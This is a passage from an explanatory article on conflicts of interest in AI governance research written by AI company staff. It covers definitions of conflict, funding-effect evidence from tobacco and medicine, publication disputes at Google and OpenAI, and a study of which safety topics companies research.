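# Conflicts of interest in governance research produced by AI companies

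## Company governance research and what counts as a conflict of interest

Company governance research is research on how to develop, release, oversee and regulate artificial intelligence (AI), written by employees or contractors of AI developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have published such work, from academic papers on how to document a model to frameworks for national legislation. The rules these authors recommend would bind the companies that pay them, and usually those companies' competitors too. Critics have therefore asked for about a decade whether the recommendations favor the company paying the author. Defenders reply that the people who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not. Both can be right about the same paper, since a researcher with a strong financial interest in a conclusion may also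 have good grounds for it.

### The teams and their readers

Most of the companies' AI governance teams date from the second half of the 2010s. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for joint work on good practice. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, opened an ethics and society unit in 2017. At Google, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a team on ethical AI until a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models ended Gebru's employment in 2020. Microsoft set up an internal ethics committee in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in December 2015, built a policy team whose members co-wrote a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Some OpenAI staff, including its policy director, Jack Clark, left and founded Anthropic in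 2021.

Company employees held differing views. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, which became one of the industry's sharpest critics.

The early publications dealt mostly with fairness tests, templates for describing datasets and models, and when a developer should withhold a model. Legislation became a central topic after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), a proposal for overseeing the most capable models, had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic now offers lawmakers a framework under which developers of such models would test them for severe risks, use independent evaluators, and disclose their risk assessments and safety incidents. The company wrote it mainly for the US government and designed its principles so that other countries could adapt them.

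Governments read this work because they had few experts of their own. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence in the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues regard some industry participation in policymaking as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view into the firms. Universities had a further reason to work with technology companies. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that these companies control much of the data on how people use their products and have far larger research budgets than the best-funded academic laboratories. Companies also gain public research money, future employees and public trust from working with universities, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of natural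 language processing, the field behind today's chatbots.

### What a rule can cost a company, or earn it

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the model on its own servers and charges customers for each use. It competes with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026), open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek were narrowing the gap in test scores but did not match how well Anthropic's products fit into large customers' systems. A rule that made open release harder would help sellers of closed models, whether or not it improved safety. Developers that release weights have the opposite interest. They cannot recall copies or watch how people use them, so a duty to monitor users or switch off a dangerous model would burden them most, and they would benefit greatly from an exemption for open-weight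 models.

Companies that rent out computing power, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, would bear the burden of any rule requiring them to identify customers or report large training runs. They would also lose sales if a rule capped the size of those runs. Developers have a financial interest in how the law assigns liability. When a hospital uses a general-purpose model and a patient is harmed, the law can hold the developer, the hospital or both liable, and the developer saves money if legal responsibility falls on its customers.

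The need for capital is another source of conflicts of interest. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Companies that spend this much depend on investors, who care whether a rule will delay a product. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) examines whether a company's legal form reduces this dependence. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI moved from a nonprofit through a capped-profit hybrid to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation combined with a trust. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic says that a public benefit corporation's directors must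 balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited this status to explain why the company takes positions on public policy. Lévesque concludes that all three companies nevertheless resolve their tensions in favor of financial interest. Her conclusion covers far more conduct than research, but this section relies only on her more modest point that directors with a duty to balance money against other goods must still take money into account.

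Researchers also have a personal financial stake in their company. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards when the company joined the stock market on November 19, 2026. At that day's closing price of $97.17, these were worth over $270 billion. One outside estimate put nearly all of the roughly 5,300 staff above $1 million each, and 600 early employees above $100 million. A rule that moved the share price by one percent would change the employees' combined wealth by nearly $3 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their exposure continued after that day. Google,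 Microsoft and Meta also pay researchers partly in stock, but those companies have large businesses besides AI models, so any one AI rule has less effect on their share prices. OpenAI's employees are closer to the position of Anthropic's.

These interests can conflict within a single firm. Google sells a closed model, gives away smaller open-weight ones and rents out computing power, so a rule that helps its closed-model business may hurt its computing business. Anyone who claims that a proposal benefits the author's employer has to say which business benefits, and by how much.

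### The three parts of a conflict

Medicine has worked on conflicts of interest for longer than computer science has. McCartney (2025), in *Conflicts of interest in healthcare*, calls them a "wicked problem" because the people who have them often also have the knowledge and skill needed for a good decision.

Much of the medical literature builds on a definition that the political theorist Dennis Thompson published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1993. Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. Steinbrook (2004) reproduces the definition in *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest*. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body within the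 National Academies, refined it in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a *risk* of undue influence.

The primary interest is what a professional role exists to serve. For a governance researcher, this is the validity of the research and, when legislators are the audience, a fair account of which rules would serve the public.

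The secondary interest is anything else that might sway the author. Pay and shares are obvious examples, but the National Academies also list professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues. Most secondary interests are legitimate. They do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money because outsiders can measure it. The National Academies do not assume that money corrupts more than ambition does.

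The third part is the conflict itself, where everyday usage is least accurate. A researcher can have a conflict of interest without giving way to it, because the term describes the researcher's situation rather than their conduct.

People told they have a conflict of interest tend to answer that they would never let money affect their judgment. The National Academies reply that outsiders cannot check this, because research involves many small decisions and motives leave few traces. Money can also influence people without their noticing. A better answer is that readers should judge the work and ignore the finances, but many readers cannot judge the work, those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and many decisions are so close that the reader's trust settles them. These problems apply with some force to AI policy, because a legislator cannot check an argument for a licensing agency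 by repeating it, as a laboratory can with an experiment.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, Rodwin objects to the whole approach. He argues that the term already had a clear meaning in law and public policy, based on fiduciary duty, which is the obligation of a trustee, lawyer or doctor to act for someone else's benefit. His objection is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. A doctor owes such a duty to the patient, but a policy researcher at Microsoft owes duties to Microsoft and has no legally enforceable duty to the senator who reads the paper. Under the legal definition, the researcher may have no conflict and may simply be an advocate. Some campaigners for stricter AI rules take this view and class all policy work inside for-profit firms as lobbying.

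That description seems fair for a company's submission to a government consultation, but it fits badly when the author publishes a scholarly article in a journal with university colleagues. Such an author invites readers to rely on their judgment as they would on any scholar's, and readers do so. Thompson's definition is preferable here because it covers that reliance, which Rodwin's narrower definition leaves out.

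The wider definition covers nearly everyone, so it is of little use without some measure of severity. The National Academies use six questions to assess severity. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the professional has. The other three concern the harm that could follow: how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the professional is to independent reviewers. A full-time policy researcher with company shares has a serious conflict by most of these measures. The researcher has especially wide discretion because policy papers, unlike clinical trials, have no standard protocol to follow. A national rule also affects everyone in the country.

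### Conflict, bias, bad faith and capture

Claims of bias, dishonesty and corrupted policy each need their own evidence. Critics often begin with a conflict of interest and infer bias from it, then dishonesty, then corrupted policy.

A critic can show that a conflict of interest exists without assessing the research itself, by pointing to an author's salary, shareholding or contract and to the payer's stake in the topic. The practical obstacle is that authors leave these facts out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 article on science-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Their roles included vice president for AI research at Meta and co-founder of Databricks and Together.ai. In a larger sample, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that one in five prominent social media papers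 disclosed a tie to industry, while half had ties that outsiders could discover. When reviewers and editors were also counted, only about one paper in five was probably independent of industry from start to finish.

**The research is biased.** This means that its conclusions lean systematically away from those disinterested researchers would have reached, and showing this requires a comparison. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studies involving a single company, Meta. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a lenient threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.1. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used stricter corrections. One of these found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the effect did not count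 as significant, though it would have under the threshold used for benefits. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the strict standard is unobjectionable on its own, but using a lenient standard for benefits and a strict one for harms suggests bias because both choices favored the company.

Governance papers seldom contain p-values to manipulate, so bias in them takes other forms. The philosopher Victor Kumar lists some in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*: an author may raise some questions and neglect equally important ones, discuss weak objections at length and strong ones only briefly, or draw a firmer conclusion than the argument supports. A single paper that suits its author's employer is very weak evidence of such bias, so a critic has to compare many papers and check whether company researchers' recommendations follow their employers' commercial positions more closely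 than outsiders' recommendations do.

Kumar was answering *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026), which calls for philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. He accepts disclosure but thinks the conflicts are insignificant, because most work on AI ethics is hostile to the industry and a few funded enthusiasts cannot bias the literature as a whole. Callender replied that most of the funding for the research proving that smoking causes lung cancer came from public and nonprofit sources, yet industry-funded reports have still had outsized effects in legislatures and the press. Callender's argument is stronger on this point, because Kumar considers only the average of the literature and a lawmaker may read just one paper.

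Bias in a literature does not prove that an author acted in bad faith, because a literature can lean one way even when every contributor is sincere. A company can support researchers who already hold views it likes and leave them alone, a process that Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. Proving bad faith requires evidence of what somebody knew or believed, such as internal messages, altered drafts or findings that disappeared. Such evidence occasionally surfaces. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in virtual reality. Meta answered that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. The case also shows that a company and its researchers may be on opposite sides.

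Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, there is no capture if a company successfully lobbies for a good rule, if legislators write a bad rule without industry influence, or if a company's campaign fails. Many commentators on AI use the term only for strict rules that shut out newcomers, the model that the economist George Stigler described in 1971. Wei and colleagues' definition also covers rules that companies have weakened for everyone.

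Capture is the hardest of these claims to prove. A critic has to identify an actual policy, define the public interest (for which the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals), and trace a causal path from the company to the result. A statute may resemble a company's paper because both drew on the same source, or because the idea is sensible. Capture can also happen without any research, for example when a lobbyist wins an exemption over the phone.

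### Hard cases of affiliation

A salaried author sometimes recommends a rule that would cost their employer money. The author still has a conflict of interest, because they still have the salary and shares, but the content of the proposal is evidence against bias. The strength of that evidence depends on who else would bear the cost. Anthropic told prospective investors that it advocates rules that could add to its compliance burdens or slow its growth "relative to competitors", as quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. It also warned them of political backlash over its safety positions, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. These statements carry some weight because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But Anthropic said only that the rules could have these effects, and lawyers draft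 such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong.

A rule can burden a large developer and still give it an advantage. If the rule costs that developer 1% of its revenue and a smaller competitor 10%, it helps protect the large developer from competition. In a statement about its donation to Public First Action, a political group, Anthropic denied any wish to hold back smaller developers and said that transparency rules should apply only to companies with the most powerful models. Lansing is unconvinced and believes that the company wants to control regulation itself. Statements of intent will not settle this disagreement, but an estimate of what each firm would pay under a particular rule might.

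A former employee who still holds shares in the company has a conflict of interest that their listed affiliation does not show. The company no longer pays them a salary, decides on their promotions or reviews their drafts, but their equity may be worth many times their old salary, and regulation still affects its value. If one of the early Anthropic employees in Cameron's report moved to a think tank, they would still have a nine-figure interest in the company. Selling the shares would end that interest, though perhaps not their loyalties. A disclosure that lists only current employers therefore omits what may be the author's largest conflict.

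*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research* says that academics with part-time company posts have a conflict by definition. It uses a 2001 definition from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, which applies because someone relies on the academic's judgment and the company tie tends to make that judgment less reliable. An academic can have a conflict under this definition without acting on it. Whether there is a conflict also depends on the subject of the research. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, responded to O'Connor and Callender that he had never published on AI in a philosophy journal and would gladly disclose the work if he did. Under Thompson's definition, the contract creates a clear conflict for a paper on AI regulation but no evident conflict for a paper on, say, the nature of knowledge.

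Some academics disclose more than any journal demands. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they reveal, includes a deliberately broad statement of interests that covers the industry affiliations of the Stanford center that houses the project. It also includes an assurance that those affiliations did not affect the scores. Readers cannot verify this, but knowing about the affiliations at least lets them look for signs of influence.

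The definition is hardest to apply when funding is indirect. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic, and the grantmaker has funded a good deal of AI policy research at nonprofits. A researcher at one of those nonprofits gains nothing directly when Anthropic's value rises. The researcher's secondary interest is the next grant, which creates a risk of bias toward Anthropic only if the funder prefers conclusions that suit the company, or if the researcher believes so. The National Academies' questions help in judging how serious such a conflict is. Money that goes to an institution under independent oversight causes less concern than money that raises a person's income, and long-term support causes more concern than a single grant. It also matters whether the funder chooses the topics. Without answers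 to such questions, readers who see "funded by an Anthropic investor" know that a connection exists but not how serious it is. The same is true for a think tank that takes money from investors in open-weight companies.

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture can have conflicts of interest too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations that seem to serve the accuser, citing statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and by Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. A developer of open-weight models who accuses a seller of closed models of using safety rules to shut out competitors stands to gain if lawmakers drop the rules. This is the same kind of conflict as the one alleged, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true. Whether a rule would keep newcomers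 out depends on its text and its costs.

Kumar argues that university critics also have a conflict of interest, because their careers reward them for finding fault with AI. This fits the National Academies' definition, which counts professional advancement as a secondary interest. He also acknowledges that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund his own essay. Academic and company conflicts differ in severity, however, because an academic critic stands to gain a publication or a promotion, while some company researchers hold shares worth more than $100 million.

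## How pay and control over publication can change research

A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias, and the best measurements of how often that bias occurs come from studies of tobacco and medical research. In those fields, research funded by an interested party reaches conclusions that favor the funder more often than other research does, a pattern called the funding effect. No one appears to have measured this effect for papers on AI governance. The evidence there is limited to accounts of how AI companies handle their researchers' work and counts of what those researchers study.

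### The funding effect in tobacco and medicine

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. They had assessors rate the quality of each article without knowing who wrote it, and recorded whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Differences in quality, peer review, topic and year did not account for the gap. All the authors were summarizing much the same evidence, so the gap must have come from which evidence they selected and how they interpreted it.

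The effect in medicine is smaller, but researchers have tested it far more often. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published their review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues graded the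 evidence for the first figure as moderate and for the second as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to support a useful conclusion.

The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients at random or keeping track of them, and they were better at hiding from participants who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can affect a study, from how it frames the question to "spin" in the conclusions. The difference could also have a more innocent cause, since a company that pays for a large trial usually has reason to expect the drug to work. That would raise the ratio even if every trial were sound.

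Not every field shows the effect. In surgery, five studies found a link between industry sponsorship and positive results and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. A review of trials of additives to infant formula, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no statistically significant link. But 32 of its 40 industry-funded trials reached a positive conclusion, against 7 of the 11 that had declared other funding. The ratio of about 1.26 is close to Cochrane's, but 11 independent trials were too few to distinguish it from chance. Mixed funding may also matter. Among the most cited clinical trials of 2019 to 2022, results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders, according to *Industry Involvement and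 Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

### What carries over to governance research

Analysts can measure a funding effect in medicine because most trials declare their funders and many share a design. A paper proposing a licensing agency has no effect size to compare with those of other papers. It resembles a review article more than a drug trial, because its author selects evidence and bases a recommendation on it. Barnes and Bero's work on tobacco reviews is therefore the better precedent, though an imperfect one. Those reviews disputed a single factual claim for which the evidence was strong, whereas disinterested experts disagree about how to regulate AI.

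Tobacco companies also paid for research on regulation itself. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, showed that the company had secretly written two reports in the 1980s which concluded that such bans had not significantly reduced smoking. A marketing professor was the named editor, and the industry's trade association helped arrange for him to present the findings to the US Congress. Davis worked from internal company documents and court testimony that became available long after the reports were published. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a study of secondhand smoke that the industry designed to prevent limits on smoking at work. AI companies normally print their employees' names and affiliations on governance papers, so readers at least know who paid the authors.

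Bias in the choice of questions matters more in governance research than in drug trials. In a drug trial, the product largely determines the question, and the result can still disappoint the sponsor. A governance researcher chooses the question, and that choice determines much of the answer. A researcher who studies how a licensing agency should assess models starts by assuming that there should be such an agency. One who studies who should compensate people harmed by a model will contribute to liability law instead. If companies pay for ten papers on licensing and one on liability, legislators will have much more detailed proposals for licensing. Checking each paper for errors would not reveal this bias, because every paper may be careful and correct.

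The tobacco industry used funding to influence research on a large scale. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts that the industry's research council boasted in 1986 of having spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Company lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive but funded research on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. Much of the science was good, and the program could serve its purpose without any single paper being wrong.

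### Hiring and the choice of topic

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several ways a company can shape research without committing fraud. Most of their examples come from social media, particularly Meta, but any company with a research department has the same managerial powers.

Pay can first influence research through the choice of whom to hire. Drug companies once funded cardiologists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. The funding helped those scientists become prominent, which spread their methods. An AI company that recruits policy researchers makes this kind of selection directly, and outsiders never see the candidates it passed over.

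A company can also change the mix of its staff over time. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) reported that OpenAI had brought in people with political, diplomatic and national security experience to run its policy work, including Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. The job of Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, narrowed from current national and international questions to preparing for a future superhuman AI. Meyer adds that fast-growing technology companies commonly place senior newcomers above early employees, so the change is weak evidence that anyone disliked Brundage's conclusions.

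After a company hires researchers, its managers and lawyers can influence what they study. The four Meta employees who gave documents to Congress alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using virtual reality headsets. Meta's published response addressed deletions but not this advice. US law restricts the collection of young children's data, so the advice may have had an ordinary legal purpose, but it would still have left the company without evidence on whether its headsets harmed children.

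A subtler choice is whether to study the product or the people who use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies' research on users' behavior with fossil fuel companies' sponsorship of work on personal carbon footprints. In one study, Facebook researchers argued that users' choices contributed more to political polarization than the company's algorithm did. That may be true, but if a research program consisted only of such studies, legislators would learn little about how the algorithm should change.

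### Selective release and review before publication

Company scientists generally work under nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so a company can release favorable results and withhold the others. For example, Facebook employees published evidence that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans followed a surge in hate speech during protests in 2020, and hate speech later declined on other platforms too, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper about an intervention that failed. They suspect the company had tried other interventions, but they cannot confirm this without its records.

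In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on content recommendation systems to take care to "strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla treat this instruction as an especially bad example of a company shaping its scientists' work. It concerned the paper's tone rather than its results, but the two are hard to separate in a policy paper, where the conclusion is a judgment about how serious a problem is.

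The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper began a few weeks before that report. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, discussed the energy use of large language models, the biases in their training data and the difficulty of documenting such large datasets. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her, as do Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who also describe the paper as already published. It appeared in March 2021, three months after she left.

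Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the process required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing bias. The complaint about missing literature is an ordinary scientific criticism, but reviewers usually respond to such gaps by asking for revisions, and Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The conference's reviewers accepted it.

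In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and co-written the paper. The company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. According to press reports, she had been searching her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Her dismissal is weaker evidence of control over publication than Gebru's departure, because Google's stated reason was a breach of security rules. The same month, Google's research managers told staff they would revise the review process.

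### Three disputes at OpenAI

Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI and a researcher at Georgetown University when she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her. According to *The New York Times*, he told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. In March 2024 Altman apologized for how he had handled the matter, though he said he had believed that a former director was harming OpenAI.

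Altman had no power to review Toner's paper before publication, and Toner, as an OpenAI director, had duties to the company that an ordinary scholar would not have. The episode mainly shows that a chief executive regarded a governance paper as a business risk. An employee with the same opinion of ChatGPT's release would have needed the company's permission to publish it.

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* gives several reasons, two of which concern research. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it released, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial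 stake in them.

What Brundage said was milder than some later press accounts, which make it sound like a protest against censorship. He considered some limits on publication reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. He encouraged others to work there, and he did not name any paper that OpenAI had stopped. Because he was not attacking the company, his admission of bias is more persuasive than it would be from an aggrieved former employee. A spokesperson quoted by Meyer said that OpenAI supported his plan to do independent research and was excited to learn from it. The company also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

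The third dispute concerned research on jobs and the economy. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. WIRED had four sources for the departures, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. The economist Tom Cunningham, who was among those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. While at OpenAI, he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*.

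OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff after Cunningham left that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world must also take responsibility for the outcomes. Neither reply fully answers the allegation, because a team can publish more papers and still hold back the unwelcome ones, and a duty to offer solutions along with problems would delay bad news more than good. However, the published accounts do not identify a finished paper that OpenAI blocked, and most of the people making the claim are anonymous.

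OpenAI's reporting structure may matter more than the resignations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Lehane, who runs global affairs. The same executive is responsible for both the company's economic findings and its political interests. Researchers know whose approval they need, so they can change a draft to suit him without being ordered to.

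### Control of data and choice of collaborators

Outsiders could correct a company's selective record if they had the data. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data, social media companies restricted researchers' access. X later told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta set up a data-sharing program, Social Science One, but researchers waited almost two years for the data and discovered only after publishing several papers that many users were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta intended this, but the company had little reason to hurry or to check the data.

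Companies can also choose which outside researchers they work with and what data they share. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. They picked their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The observer appointed to monitor the project called this "independence by permission". In a newer project, Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenagers but not on the particular posts those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that material close to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories will not be able to check that finding without data on the posts.

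Grants extend this influence to people who never work inside a company. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the published records of computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto for money from 14 large technology companies. Of the professors whose funding they could determine, 52% had received grants or awards from at least one of the companies, as had 58% of those who had also published on AI ethics. Including past jobs, internships and support during graduate study raised the figures to 84% and 97%.

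The last figure is the best known and the least reliable. It covers 33 people and leaves out 16 other ethics authors who did not publish enough information to classify. Leaving them out inflates the percentage, because a single internship was enough to put a professor in the "yes" group, while a "no" required a fairly complete record. With them included, at least 65% had some tie. There is also little sign that companies singled out ethics scholars, since 58% is close to the 52% for computer scientists in general. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, and they do not claim that the companies meant to manipulate anyone. They argue that applicants will adjust their questions to suit a funder whether or not it asks them to. Google has used similar reasoning against its critics, dismissing reports by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle,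 a competitor, helped fund the group.

The share of AI research with industry ties depends heavily on which ties and papers are counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that industry had funded about 10% of those from 2018 to 2022. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* reports that nearly 80% of a sample of highly cited machine learning papers from 2018 and 2019 had a corporate tie through funding or an author's job. The lower figure misses company employees, whose salaries seldom appear in acknowledgments, and the higher one covers only highly cited work. Neither figure measures whether the papers favor the companies.

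### What companies study less

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of topic choice in AI. It compares the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six US universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington) between January 2020 and March 2025.

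Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI and kept about half by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation". They then used an OpenAI language model to select the papers that concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and to assign each of these to one of eight categories, such as alignment (training a model to behave as people intend), testing, or ethics and bias. For joint papers, they divided the credit among institutions by their number of authors. They also searched the whole collection by keyword for papers on risky uses and on problems that appear once a product is on the market.

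Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, and universities devoted 12%. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. The companies had 67 papers on risky uses and market problems (4% of their output), and the universities had 217 (6%). The subjects included medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and errors such as hallucinations. Neither group had published anything on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although lawsuits had already alleged such harms.

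The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and two subjects account for nearly all of it, though Strauss and colleagues describe it as severe neglect by companies. The universities published 53 papers on medicine and 53 on misinformation, while the companies published 9 and 8. On the other six subjects combined, the companies' share was slightly higher than the universities', about 3.5% against 3.2%. Companies wrote proportionally twice as much as universities about hallucinations and coding errors, which customers notice and developers have a commercial reason to fix. Stanford, New York University and Washington have medical schools, which could explain much of the difference on medicine, but the shortage of company work on misinformation is harder to explain innocently.

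The design has other limits. The model sorted papers by title and abstract alone. Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's website, so they probably undercounted its work. They also left out system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, some of which report tests for persuasion and other risks in the list. The count could not include research that companies never released. Their definition of governance research includes much technical work, and policy papers made up only a small part of what the companies published. The study therefore provides evidence about which safety problems companies examine, but almost none about whether their policy recommendations favor them.

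A count of papers also cannot establish motives. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief, common among the founders and early staff of several AI companies, that the gravest danger comes from the model itself and lies in the future. Someone who believes this will study alignment rather than medical errors regardless of who pays them. The universities' low figure suggests that access to data is another cause, since companies hold the logs of how people use their products and outsiders mostly lack them. One author, Tim O'Reilly, is affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, and publishers have a financial interest in how AI companies treat copyright, one of the subjects the study calls neglected.

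### Unfavorable findings that companies published

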